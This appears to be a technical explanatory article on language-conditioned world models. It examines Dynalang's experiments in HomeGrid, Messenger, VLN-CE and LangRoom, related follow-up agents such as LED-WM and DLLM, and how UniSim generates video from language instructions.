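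However, these scores come from the training games. An agent could do well on them by learning how particular sentences relate to particular games, then fail when a test uses new wording or gives a familiar entity a new role. Messenger has separate test games to check for this, but Lin and colleagues did not report results on them.

### Instructions in scanned homes

VLN-CE (Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments) is visually much more complex. The agent moves through 3D scans of real homes and follows instructions written by paid volunteers on the internet, such as "Go past the bed to the door". The training set has 10,819 different instructions for 61 scenes. At each step, the agent receives a colour image and a depth image. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop.

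The reward at each step depends on whether the agent got closer to the goal. Stopping in the right place adds 1,000 and stopping elsewhere subtracts 10. Passing through the right place without stopping does not count, so the agent has to recognise the end of the route.

Dynalang successfully followed significantly more instructions than R2D2. It was not competitive with the best methods of the time, many of which learned from expert demonstrations or had architectures designed for navigation. Like the Messenger scores, the success rates were measured during training, on instructions and scenes sampled from the training set.

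This experiment had a more limited aim than the other two. Lin and colleagues wanted to check that putting instructions into a world model does not make an agent worse at following them. The comparison with R2D2 supports this, but doesn't test whether the agent benefits from knowledge about the home that the instruction leaves out.

### Network size and number of runs

Dynalang had about 10 times as many parameters as R2D2 on HomeGrid, 15 times as many on Messenger and 27 times as many on VLN-CE. The HomeGrid ratio understates the gap, because about 16 million of R2D2's 27 million parameters are in its first text layer, which connects 32,100 possible tokens to 512 units.

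To test whether the baselines were limited by their size, Lin and colleagues trained R2D2 with 1.7, 10 and 37 million parameters and IMPALA with 1.5, 8.8 and 34 million. The larger versions did no better. This makes it less likely that a somewhat bigger baseline would have caught up with Dynalang, but the largest one tested was only a quarter of Dynalang's size on Messenger and about an eighth on HomeGrid.

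Size may also help a world-model agent more than it helps the other agents. If a large network needs the frequent feedback that prediction provides, then part of the benefit of a world model is that it makes training a large network possible. Training a 10-million-parameter version of Dynalang would show how much of its lead depends on size.

Dynalang also reused its experience more. Its training ratio was 32 or 64 in these environments, while R2D2's replay ratio was 7, although the two programs may count these ratios differently. The third stage of Messenger took Dynalang the equivalent of 24 days on a single GPU. The comparisons give each agent the same number of steps of experience, so they do not show which agent learns most from the same amount of computing.

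The other main concern is the small number of runs. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when only the random starting values change, and most of these comparisons use two runs per agent. If an agent completed 4 HomeGrid tasks in one run and 5 in another, the average would be 4.5, but the standard 95% confidence interval would extend from about −1.9 to 10.9. Five runs with the same average and standard deviation would narrow it to between about 3.6 and 5.4.

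The overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. Dynalang came out ahead in three different environments and improved with all three types of hint, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Establishing smaller differences, such as which type of hint helps most, would require more runs.

### Is it the reading or the predicting?

One could test whether predicting text helps by removing the token loss while still feeding text to the encoder and keeping the other five losses. If this version earned as much reward as the full agent, reading the text would be enough. If it earned less, the difference would be the benefit of reconstructing the text.

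Lin and colleagues present results that support feeding text into a world model, but they do not report an experiment that separates the benefit of predicting text from the benefit of reading it.

The Dynalang paper also tested R2D2 with an added layer that reconstructed the current image and text from the LSTM's memory, which made no meaningful difference. Reconstruction therefore doesn't improve every agent that receives text. But R2D2 doesn't use imagined rollouts, and the added loss covered only the current step, so the result provides little evidence about predicting future text or about the token loss in Dynalang.

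In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) provide an outside comparison of Dynalang with DreamerV3, which receives no text. They ran Dynalang's official code in Minecraft and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The text, which they turned into sentence vectors, consisted of automatic descriptions of what had just changed and goals suggested by a version of GPT.

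| Game and measure | Dynalang | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, score after 1 million steps | 16.4 ± 1.7 | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Crafter, reward after 1 million steps | 11.5 ± 1.4 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Minecraft, reward after 100 million steps | 8.9 ± 0.4 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |

The Crafter score reflects how often the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements. Dynalang leads on this score by little more than one standard deviation and is slightly behind on both rewards. Together, reading and predicting text made little difference here. One likely reason is that the descriptions covered changes the agent could often see for itself. In HomeGrid, by contrast, a hint can describe a room that the agent has not entered.

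Liu and colleagues also built an agent, DLLM, that uses predicted text directly. Its world model has the same six types of loss as Dynalang's and predicts a sentence vector for each change in the game. If an imagined step produces a vector close enough to one of the suggested goals, the agent earns an extra reward. This bonus shrinks as a goal becomes familiar, which encourages the agent to try something new. With goals from GPT-4, DLLM scored 26.4 in Crafter after a million steps, compared with Dynalang's 16.4. On a smaller and slightly modified version of HomeGrid, it did 27.7% better than Dynalang, the strongest of the other agents.

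Dynalang also received the suggested goals, so DLLM's advantage probably comes mostly from the bonus. The agent computes this bonus by comparing its text predictions with the goals, so it needs to predict text. But the experiment does not test whether learning to predict text improved the latent state itself.

Experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of a text loss use quite different agents. *CoT-WAM* (2026) describes a robot controller in which a vision-language model first learns to describe subtasks and generate images of goals. Removing only the text loss lowered the success rate by 0.55 percentage points on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and by 1.90 points on LIBERO-Plus, a more varied version. Removing the loss on goal images lowered it by 0.50 and 4.75 points. Learning to produce text helped a little in this system, but learning to produce goal images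 helped more on LIBERO-Plus.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares teams of agents with and without language training. In one condition, every team used the same perfect messages from an outside program, so the teams differed only in whether the agents had learned language themselves. The language-trained teams performed better, both in this condition and when agents could not communicate. This suggests that learning to use language can improve an agent in ways that receiving good messages does not, though these agents have no Dynalang-style world model.

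A third experiment tests whether the content of the predictions matters. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a small language model to complete tasks in text-based environments while predicting the text that follows each action. The model completed 77.9% of household tasks in ALFWorld and 68.6% of shopping tasks in WebShop. When the researchers paired actions with the wrong outcomes, or replaced the outcomes with random tokens, performance fell close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. So most of the benefit came from learning what actions lead to, rather than from having more words to predict.

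That finding may not carry over directly to HomeGrid. In a text-based environment, the next text describes the result of the agent's action, so predicting the text means predicting what the action will do. In HomeGrid, much of the text arrives at random moments, and the agent's actions have little influence on its wording. The same work also found that using ordinary cross-entropy as the loss, as Dynalang does for its HomeGrid tokens, reduced success to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, possibly because the model overfitted unpredictable tokens.

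### Games the agent has not seen

Nguyen and Lee studied whether text helps an agent in new situations, which is a separate question from how well the agent does on training games. They used LED-WM, an agent built on DreamerV3 that replaces Dynalang's token stream with an explicit way of matching sentences to entities.

A frozen T5 first turns each sentence of the manual into a vector. The agent records how each entity moves. At each step, it computes the dot product of two unit vectors, one pointing from the agent to the entity and the other in the direction the entity just moved. Suppose the agent is at (5, 5) and a plane moves from (5, 7) to (5, 8). Both vectors are (0, 1), so the dot product is 1, which means the plane is moving directly away. If the plane moves from (5, 8) to (5, 7), the dot product is −1, which means it is approaching.

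One small network turns the entity's symbol and movement record into a query vector q, and another turns each sentence into a key vector k. The agent scores every pairing with the attention formula

score = q · k / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors, here 128. It then converts the scores for each entity into weights that add up to 1. If the plane's scores for three sentences are 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The agent uses these weights to average vectors that represent the content of the sentences, and puts the result in the plane's cell on the grid. That cell now contains mostly information from the first sentence. A convolutional network processes the whole grid, and the result goes into the DreamerV3 world model.

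The test games on the first stage of Messenger use synonyms, new groupings of familiar entities and new roles. The second stage also changes how the entities move. Each training game has one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, but a test game might have three that chase. A variant called S2-dev has new games with the same combination of movements as in training. The third stage tests new games with decoys.

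Nguyen and Lee trained Dynalang with its published code and settings and tested it on these games. They list its win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, next to percentages for the other agents. These must be fractions if each of the five runs covered 1,000 games, as the description implies. A single win among 5,000 games would add 0.02 percentage points to the average, so 0.03% would be impossible. Converted to percentages, the results are:

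| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | S2-dev | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang, as Nguyen and Lee trained it | 3 | 4 | – | 3 |
| EMMA without earlier stages | 85 | 45 | – | 10 |
| EMMA with earlier stages | 88 | 95 | – | 22 |
| CRL | 88 | 76 | – | 32 |
| LED-WM | 100 | 51.6 | 96.6 | 35.0 |

CRL is an agent without a world model, designed not to rely on accidental patterns in training, such as a dog usually being the goal. The figures for EMMA and CRL come from earlier papers.

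Nguyen and Lee conclude that Dynalang fails to generalise to unseen games, and suggest that this is because it has no explicit mechanism for linking language to each entity. The result is a strong reason not to treat Lin and colleagues' training scores as evidence of general language understanding. But Dynalang's 3% win rate on the first stage is puzzling, because an agent that ignored the manual and walked to an entity at random should win about a third of the time. Dynalang may have memorised roles that the test games then changed, or learned to avoid entities altogether, or something may have gone wrong in the new training runs. Its win rate on the training games would help distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and Lee report only its test results.

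Training on the later stages also differed. Lin and colleagues started each stage from an agent that had mastered the previous one, but Nguyen and Lee did not do this for Dynalang. Starting this way raised EMMA's win rate on the second stage from 45% to 95%. The difference in training cannot explain the poor result on the first stage, which has no earlier stage to start from.

LED-WM's win rate drops from 96.6% to 51.6% when the test games contain new combinations of movements, and both CRL and EMMA with earlier stages do much better on that test. On the third stage, LED-WM is only slightly ahead of CRL.

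LED-WM did better on Messenger-WM, a version of the game whose training set includes more combinations of movements. A perfect game scores 1.5. LED-WM averaged 1.31 on new groupings of entities, 1.15 on new roles and movements, and 1.16 when both were new. The best scores for EMMA-LWM, another agent with a language-conditioned world model, were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62, even though it had expert demonstrations to learn from.

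Nguyen and Lee also used LED-WM's world model to train the policy further for specific test games. They gave the model a new game's manual and first observation, and trained the policy on the imagined games it generated. On the third stage of Messenger, the average score rose from −0.11 to −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.12 after the extra training. On S2-dev it rose from 1.448 to 1.451. The imagined games were accurate enough to help slightly, but not accurate enough to produce a large improvement.

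In LED-WM, Nguyen and Lee removed DreamerV3's reconstruction decoder because they found that it harmed the policy's ability to generalise. LED-WM therefore reads manuals without having to reproduce their text, and it still won every test game on the first stage. Nguyen and Lee do not give scores with and without the decoder, and they also changed the encoder, the way the agent selects past experience and the number of steps over which it predicts rewards. The comparison with Dynalang therefore does not show which of these changes led to the improvement.

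An agent can learn to use a manual in new games without predicting text. Messenger is well suited to this because each manual sentence gives an entity's role, and the reward for reaching that entity depends directly on the role. Learning to predict rewards can therefore train the encoder to represent what the sentence means. In HomeGrid, a sentence about the plates may be unrelated to the current task, so reward prediction does little to train the agent to remember it. A token loss would help more there, which makes HomeGrid a better place than Messenger to test Dynalang with and without that loss.

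## Can the agent learn from text alone, and can it speak?

Dynalang's world model can learn from text alone because it can be trained to predict words without actions or rewards. Lin and colleagues trained the model on text before the agent played any games, and the agent's scores in Messenger improved. They also built LangRoom, a small environment in which the agent answers questions by choosing words as actions.

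### Pretraining without pictures or rewards

R2D2 could learn nothing from plain text, because it contains no rewards. Lin and colleagues expect agents in realistic settings to need large amounts of offline training on text, since learning a language only through play is slow.

To pretrain the model, they feed it one token per step and set the image and the action to zero. They also switch off the image, reward and continue losses. If these losses stayed on, the model would learn that every sentence leads to a black picture and no reward. The token loss and the prediction loss still apply. (The regulariser may apply too. The written description leaves it on, but the pseudocode omits it.)

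When the agent starts to play, it continues training the pretrained world model, now on images, words, actions and rewards together. The actor and critic start from scratch because the text contains no actions or rewards for them to learn from.

For the world model, pretraining on text is much like receiving the manual at the start of a Messenger game. But the model can't learn from text alone which symbol on the grid the word "ferry" goes with, so it has to learn that by playing.

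Text can still make this easier to learn. Nguyen and Lee give the example of a manual that uses "scientist" where an earlier one used "researcher". A model trained on many sentences in which the two words play similar roles may give them similar codes. What the agent then learns about the researcher in one game would partly carry over to the scientist in another.

### Manuals, stories and T5

Lin and colleagues tested pretraining on the second stage of Messenger, without first training any agent on the easier first stage. An agent with one-hot tokens, which carry no information about meaning, struggles under these conditions. The researchers compared it with an agent that received T5's token vectors and with two agents with world models pretrained on text.

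| Token input | Text used for pretraining | Result on stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | None | Lowest score |
| One-hot | Manuals from stage 2 games | Closes much of the gap to T5 |
| T5 vectors | None | Well above one-hot without pretraining |
| One-hot | TinyStories | Ends above T5 |

TinyStories is a collection of 2 million short children's stories, about 500 million tokens, that other researchers generated with GPT-4. The stories helped more than the game's own manuals, even though they are not about couriers and enemies. This is probably because TinyStories is much larger, since Lin and colleagues describe the manuals as a small amount of text. The experiment doesn't show that general text helps more than the same amount of text about the game.

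Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on TinyStories worked better than using T5 embeddings because it let the model learn how text unfolds over time before it had to play. This is plausible because T5 supplies a useful vector for each token, but Dynalang's memory still has to learn how to combine those vectors over several steps. Pretraining on the stories trains both the token representations and the memory.

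However, the two agents also differ in their token loss, which is squared error for T5 vectors and cross-entropy for one-hot tokens. An agent that received T5 vectors and was pretrained on TinyStories would help separate these explanations.

The comparison between one-hot agents with and without pretraining is cleaner, because both have the same inputs and losses once play begins. It is also the best evidence from Dynalang that predicting text improves the latent state, since the model learned only from text during pretraining and what it learned helped on a task with pictures and rewards. The comparison doesn't show whether the token loss helps an agent that is already learning from play. The scores also come from the training games again, so pretraining may have helped the agent fit those games without helping it understand new manuals.

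*From Word to World* (2025) reports a similar benefit in agents built from large language models. It compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. In the standard method, the model imitates successful behaviour and then learns from reward. The alternative adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. This stage made reinforcement learning more stable and raised the final success rate in ALFWorld and in SciWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. Because the model practised on the environments it would later act in, the added stage is closer to pretraining Dynalang on Messenger manuals than on children's stories, although the manuals contain no actions.

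### Text sampled from the world model

A world model trained on TinyStories can also generate text. Lin and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of a story, then ran it forward for 10 steps without new input, decoding a token from the prior code at each step.

In one story, a boy called Tom has lost his belt, and the prompt ends as his mother sees him. One sample continued with "asked, 'Why are you sad, Tom?'", exactly as in the original. Another began "asked, 'Howeny, I did, get". In a story about a rhinoceros that finds an icy hill, one sample read "She thought it would be fun banana scary, andffy".

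Lin and colleagues call the samples "surprisingly coherent, although still below the quality of modern language models". This seems fair, since many samples have a sensible subject and verb, but few reach ten tokens without a mistake.

The main reason is probably that no loss directly trains the model to give the next token a high probability. The prediction loss compares codes and has a floor of 1 nat.

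This floor matters more with text alone than in a game, because there are no picture details to add to the divergence. In these stories, the word after "Once upon a" is almost always "time". Once the prior gives the code for "time" a probability of about 0.37, the divergence is down to 1 nat and this step stops training the prior, even though the model could still draw a code for another word nearly two times out of three. An ordinary language model would keep learning until the probability was close to 1. What the prior learns from other sentences may push the probability higher, and several samples do contain "Once upon a time", but others contain "Once day" and "Once heard a kind girl".

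The prior's independent draws can also mix the codes for two words, as in the "kitchen" and "dining" example. Any mistake stays in memory and affects the words that follow.

These weaknesses matter less when the model guides an agent. To act well after the sentence "the bottle is in the living room", the agent needs a state that helps predict where the bottle is, not the ability to write the next sentence. So the same pretraining can improve the agent's play even if the model writes poor stories.

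### Answering questions in LangRoom

In LangRoom, the agent has to find something out and then speak. The room has four objects, fixed in the four corners, but their colours are random. The agent sees only part of the room (5 by 5 cells in the released version), so it can't see all the objects at once.

At each time step the agent chooses one of five movements, including staying still, and can also output one of 15 tokens, so it can speak while moving. The environment supplies a question such as "what color is the ball?", one token per step. After a silence of random length, the environment supplies the answer, such as "it is blue". It then changes all the colours and supplies a new question, and this repeats until the episode ends after 200 steps.

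The agent has to output the colour at the same step as the environment does. Its rewards are:

- +1 for the right colour at that step
- −0.1 for a wrong colour at that step
- −0.01 for speaking at any other step
- 0 for silence

The agent gets no reward for walking to the right object or looking at it. It has to learn that these actions lead to a better answer later.

If there are four equally likely colours, an agent that stays where it is and guesses when the answer is due earns an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175 per question. An agent that has seen the ball earns 1. Seeing the ball therefore adds 0.825, but only if the agent sees it before the answer begins. The agent also has to look again for every question, because the colours change.

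The world model can learn much of this without the agent speaking. When the agent is near the ball as the answer arrives, the model can connect the colour in the picture with the word that follows "it is". If the agent is elsewhere, the model can learn only which colours are possible. The reward decoder learns that the agent gets a point when its word matches the environment's.

The actor then trains in imagined rollouts. It can probably learn the last step first, naming the colour when the ball is in view and "it is" has just arrived. The critic then learns to give a high value to states where the agent has seen the ball. After that, a rollout that starts just after the question scores higher if the agent walks to the ball's corner than if it stays away. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to walk there, even though the reward comes many steps later.

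Lin and colleagues trained the agent for 45 million steps, during which it answered more and more questions correctly. In their example, they ask about the ball, and the agent walks to the ball's corner and outputs "it is blue". The first two words are unnecessary, and each reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, so the rewards give it no reason to include them.

The environment is very simple, and Lin and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The questions and answers follow fixed templates, and the agent only has to choose the colour. Still, the result shows that one latent state can guide both what the agent looks at and what it says.

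### From 15 words to 10,000

LangRoom's vocabulary has just the 15 tokens needed to ask and answer its questions. When Lin and colleagues enlarged it to 10,000 by adding dummy tokens that never appear in the questions or answers, the agent failed to learn the task.

They think the reason is that reinforcement learning can't search so many possible actions. An agent that picks tokens at random will output the right colour about once in 15 attempts if there are 15 tokens, but only about once in 10,000 if there are 10,000. Nearly all the other attempts are penalised, so an agent that learns only from reward may well learn to stay silent before it discovers that speaking can earn a reward.

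The world model already has the information that the actor lacks. It has received thousands of answers, so it can predict that a colour will follow "it is", and often which one. Lin and colleagues used this by adding a term to the part of the actor's loss that encourages varied actions:

KL[π(l_t^act | h_t, z_t) ‖ sg(p(l̂_{t+1} | ĥ_{t+1}, ẑ_{t+1}))]

The left side is the actor's probability for each word it could output now. The right side is the world model's probability for each token that could arrive at the next step, which the decoder computes from the predicted memory and the prior code. The term grows when the actor puts probability on words to which the world model assigns low probability. Because of the stop-gradient (sg), the term trains only the actor. Without it, training could also reduce the term by changing the world model's predictions to match the actor's outputs.

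Suppose the agent has seen that the ball is blue and has just received "it is". The world model gives "blue" a probability of 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over the remaining 9,999 tokens. An actor that chooses evenly among all 10,000 tokens has a divergence of about 3.5. An actor that always chooses the same dummy token has a divergence of about 12.7. An actor that gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of about 0.05.

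This guides the actor toward words worth trying before it has received any reward for them. With the term added, the agent with 10,000 tokens answered questions as well as an agent with 15.

The agent still needs the reward as well as the term. If the agent hasn't seen the ball, the world model predicts a colour but not which one. The actor therefore learns from the term to avoid the dummy tokens, and from the reward to go and look. It also has to learn from the reward when to be silent. While a question is arriving, the world model predicts more words of the question, so the term pulls the actor towards repeating them, with a penalty of 0.01 for each word. A pull like this would also explain why an agent might say "it is" before "blue".

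Lin and colleagues compare the method to reinforcement learning for large language models, where a similar penalty keeps the model's output close to an earlier version's so that it doesn't earn reward by producing strange text. In LangRoom, the actor instead stays close to a world model that is still learning and takes in pictures as well as words.

In this experiment, predicting text clearly helps the agent act. An agent that took in the questions but never learned to predict tokens would have no token probabilities to use on the right side of the formula. But dummy tokens are much easier to ignore than real words. The world model never receives a dummy token, so it quickly learns to give them almost no probability, and a fixed list of the 15 useful tokens would have excluded them just as well. If 10,000 words were actually in use, many would be plausible at each step, and the world model's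 prediction would narrow the choice much less.

LangRoom also supplies the correct answer after every question, so the world model can learn which word to expect. In an environment that never gave the answer, the model's predictions would be a poor guide to what the agent should say.

### Reconstructed, forecast and spoken words

Dynalang can produce text in three ways, which can give different words at the same moment. For example, they might differ when the agent is looking at a blue ball and has just received the word "is" in "it is blue".

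| Output | What the model computes it from | What trains it | Word in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The current memory and posterior code | The token loss | "is" |
| Forecast | The next memory and prior code | The prediction loss, with a decoder trained by the token loss | "blue" |
| Spoken word | The actor's choice, given the current state | Reward, and in LangRoom the pull towards the forecast | "blue" |

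A reconstruction repeats a word the model has just received, so it can be perfect even if the agent has never seen the ball.

The forecast depends on what the agent has seen. If the agent hasn't seen the ball, a good model would sample each colour in proportion to its probability. The samples about Tom and the rhinoceros are chains of forecasts, and the word "kitchen" in the HomeGrid example about the plates was a single forecast.

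The agent chooses what to say based on the reward it expects. In LangRoom, a right answer gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives −0.1, so guessing has a positive average reward whenever the chance of being right is above 1 in 11. An agent that is 20% sure of "blue" should still say it if no other colour is more likely, for an average reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. It would say the same word if it were certain, so the word alone doesn't show how confident the agent is, though drawing many samples from its forecast could.

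The agent's forecasts and speech also have different targets, since it learns to forecast the word the environment will supply but to say the word that earns reward. If the environment called every blue ball "green" but rewarded the agent for saying "blue", a well-trained model would forecast "green" and the reward would train the agent to say "blue". In LangRoom, the agent earns reward by saying the same word the environment will supply, so a correct answer there can't show whether it has learned to describe the ball or to anticipate the next word, let alone whether its words report what it believes.

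## How does UniSim simulate video from language?

UniSim is a world model that takes a language command and generates video of the result. It doesn't produce text or predict rewards. Yang, Du and colleagues built it (*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*, 2023) so that robots and other agents could practise on generated video instead of in the real world.

Given an image of a kitchen and the words "open the drawer", UniSim generates a short video in which the drawer opens. The video for the next instruction starts where this one ends. The name is short for "universal simulator", where "universal" means that many kinds of action share a single format, not that UniSim can simulate everything.

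### One format for every action

Internet photographs show a great many objects but little movement. Robot recordings show precise movements, but there are far fewer of them. Yang and colleagues therefore combined 14 sources and converted each one into pairs of an action and a video:

- **Captions.** An internet photograph becomes a video with one frame, and its caption, such as "a person walking", becomes the action.
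- **Labels and task descriptions.** Videos of people and robots often come with a short text about the activity, which becomes the action.
- **Robot controls.** The program rounds each control value, such as a sideways movement of the arm, to one of 4,096 levels.
- **Camera motions.** 3D scans of buildings contain no actions, so the researchers cut them into views and used the camera positions to construct actions such as "turn left".

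UniSim uses T5 to turn the text into vectors, then attaches any control values to them. Unlike Dynalang, UniSim receives the whole instruction before it generates the video.

One training source, LAION-400M, has about 400 million captioned photographs, while another has about 710 simulated walks through scanned houses. Yang and colleagues gave every source a weight of 0.05 or 0.1 in the training mix, without careful tuning. The walks got 0.1 and LAION-400M got 0.05, so each walk counted about a million times as much as each photograph. Adding the dataset's name to the action improved the video for small sources like the walks, but made the model generalise less well to other scenes.

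### From noise to a video segment

UniSim generates the next segment of video, o_t, from a few earlier frames, h_{t−1}, and the action, a_{t−1}. It samples the segment from a learned distribution:

p(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Given the text "put cup", UniSim generated cups of different colours in different samples. A network trained with squared error to output a single video would tend to blur these outcomes together. UniSim instead uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps.

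In training, the program mixes noise ε into a real video segment, and the network estimates the noise:

noisy segment = √(1 − β) × o_t + √β × ε

If β is 0.36, a pixel value of 0.5 with noise of 1.0 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. The network receives this 1.0, along with the earlier frames and the action. If it estimates the noise as 0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and the original pixel value works out to (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8, or about 0.58. To generate a new segment, UniSim starts from pure noise and estimates the noise 256 times, removing some of it each time.

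A video model can produce a plausible continuation while largely ignoring the instruction. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the action and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε = (1 + η) × ε(with action) − η × ε(without action)

Suppose the estimates for one pixel are 0.5 with "open the drawer" and 0.3 without it. If the guidance strength η is 2, the program uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. This pushes the video towards outcomes that fit the words.

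The main network generates 16 frames of 24 by 40 pixels, and two more networks enlarge them to 192 by 320. UniSim has 5.6 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Dynalang's HomeGrid version, and took 20 days to train on 512 Google TPU-v3 chips.

For longer simulations, UniSim uses autoregressive rollout, in which four frames from each generated segment serve as the history for the next. In one demonstration, UniSim carried out eight instructions in a row and kept an orange and a can in the drawers where earlier instructions had put them.

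### How much history helps

Yang and colleagues tested UniSim with different sets of earlier frames from Ego4D, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras. They measured the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real videos are more alike. The FVD was 315.7 with one earlier frame, 237.0 with four frames spread increasingly far into the past, and 211.3 with the four most recent frames. Using more than four frames gave no further improvement.

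This is good evidence that a few frames are better than one for generating realistic movement. But FVD does not measure whether the right object is in a drawer, so it can't show that four frames are enough for a simulator. Yang and colleagues expected longer histories to help in tasks such as going back to fetch something.

Model size and training data also affected the FVD. It fell from 277.9 with 500 million parameters to 224.6 with 1.6 billion, but more than tripling the size again only lowered it to 211.3. Removing the internet data from the full model's training raised the FVD to 307.8.

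### Training other models on generated video

Yang and colleagues tested UniSim as a source of training data in three ways.

The first was planning several moves ahead. In Language Table, a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, and most recordings show one block moving a short way. The researchers gave UniSim three to five scripted instructions in a row and treated the final frame as the goal. Whatever that frame showed, the instructions served as a correct plan for reaching it. They generated 10,000 such sequences and used them to train a vision-language model to produce instructions from images and text.

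In a software simulation of the table, this policy reduced the distance between the moved blocks and their targets by an average of 34%, compared with 11% for a policy trained on the short recordings. Each average comes from five runs and has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the difference between the two policies is only about 1.25 times its own standard error, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

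UniSim also served as an environment for reinforcement learning. A policy with 3 billion parameters first learned to imitate recordings, then trained in video generated by UniSim. Its success rate on 48 tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.81. On tasks with few demonstrations, such as "point to the blue block", it rose from 0.12 to 0.71.

The researchers judged these successes by eye from rollouts in UniSim itself, so the policy could have learned to exploit errors in the simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did. Yang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot without further training and showed examples of it succeeding, but these do not establish a success rate.

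The third test was captioning. The researchers generated four videos from each of 30,740 video descriptions and trained PaLI-X, a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters, to recover the descriptions from the videos. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Training for PaLI-X | ActivityNet | MSR-VTT | VATEX | SMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
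| No finetuning | 15.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Real ActivityNet videos | 54.9 | 24.9 | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| UniSim videos | 46.2 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 20.6 |

Training PaLI-X on real videos gave better captions for ActivityNet, the collection that supplied the descriptions, but training it on generated videos gave better captions for the other three collections. Yang and colleagues think the model trained on real videos overfitted to ActivityNet. Generating four videos for each description may also have helped. Either way, UniSim's videos contain much of what the descriptions specify. PaLI-X writes its captions from the finished videos, without access to UniSim's internal computations.

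### Four differences from Dynalang

| | Dynalang | UniSim |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A recurrent state, updated at every step | A few frames from the previous segment |
| Text | Input and output | Input only |
| Reward | A decoder that uses the same latent state as the image decoder | A separate model that estimates how many steps remain |
| Training data | The agent's own experience, sometimes after pretraining on text | Existing datasets |

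UniSim can lose objects that are out of view. If someone in a simulated video puts an apple in a drawer, closes it and does something else, the apple can be gone when the drawer opens again. Yang and colleagues explain that this happens when the past frames given to the model no longer show the apple going in. They acknowledge that an ideal model would use some recurrent state to draw on everything that has happened so far, but they found that using a few frames made the problem much simpler.

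The same limit affects probabilities. In the hallway example, a glance into the kitchen lowered the probability of a bottle there from 1/2 to 1/6. If UniSim's four frames show only the hallway wall, that glance can't affect the next segment, so even a perfectly trained model would generate a bottle in half of its kitchens. Dynalang's recurrent memory can retain the 1/6 estimate through the hallway.

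When Yang and colleagues gave UniSim the instruction "wash hands" for a scene with a robot at a table, it sometimes turned the table into a sink. In other cases the camera turned away and a sink appeared. They would prefer the model to detect impossible actions, but its only output is video. Its training data probably also encouraged the mistake. The text usually described something that happened in the video, so the model had few chances to learn what happens when an instruction can't be carried out. Classifier-free guidance then pushes the video further towards matching the text.

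A more basic difference between the two models is that the text given to UniSim can determine what is in the scene, whereas a hint in HomeGrid is only evidence about where the bottle already is and can be wrong. In one demonstration, UniSim simulated removing a towel, and the researchers chose the object underneath by naming it in the instruction. Because there is no separate fact for such an instruction to be wrong about, UniSim doesn't need to learn how far to trust a speaker.

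**Reward.** For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations to estimate d(o, g), the number of steps left before the robot achieves goal g, given image o. The reward is the reduction in this number, multiplied by 0.05:

r_t = −0.05 × [d(o_{t+1}, g) − d(o_t, g)]

If an action reduces the estimate from 30 steps to 28, the reward is 0.1. The same simulator works with any reward model, so a new task doesn't require new video training. However, the reward model learned only from demonstrations that ended in success, and it scores generated images by their appearance, so if the simulator moves a block to its target by mistake, the policy still gets a reward. Dynalang can also predict false rewards.

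UniSim doesn't learn from what a policy does while training in it. If the policy discovers an action that UniSim simulates badly, more practice there makes the policy rely on that error. In Dynalang, the agent also tries the action in its environment, and the world model trains on the result.

Most of UniSim's robot data comes from four types of robot, so Yang and colleagues expect limited generalisation to others. They also consider it unsuitable for actions that change nothing visible, such as gripping a stationary cup with more force.

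### Longer memory

Later simulators retain far more than four frames. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that generates 24 frames per second from a text prompt while a user moves through the scene. The model's visual memory extends up to a minute back, or about 1,440 frames. It uses the video it has already generated to produce each new frame, so trees beside a building can leave the view and return unchanged.

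*RELIC* (2025) describes a more compact method, in which a 14-billion-parameter model stores compressed versions of past frames with the camera's position and retrieves them when the camera returns. This method is well suited to remembering places, but it doesn't directly record facts that the camera can't see. *AlayaWorld* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own video model, which represents the state of objects only through visible consequences.

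An explicit record could help keep track of the apple. *Generative World Simulation with DAO and JING* (2026) describes a system in which DAO tracks characters, objects, spaces, the relationships between them, the time and current events. An entry for "apple, in drawer" could stay in the record through any number of frames that show something else. The system would still have to update the entry correctly and generate video that matches it.

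Long memory remained difficult in 2026, especially for models that have to run in real time. According to *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), openly released models rarely combine long memory, high resolution and real-time interaction. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) names persistent spatial memory as the main capability its model still lacks.

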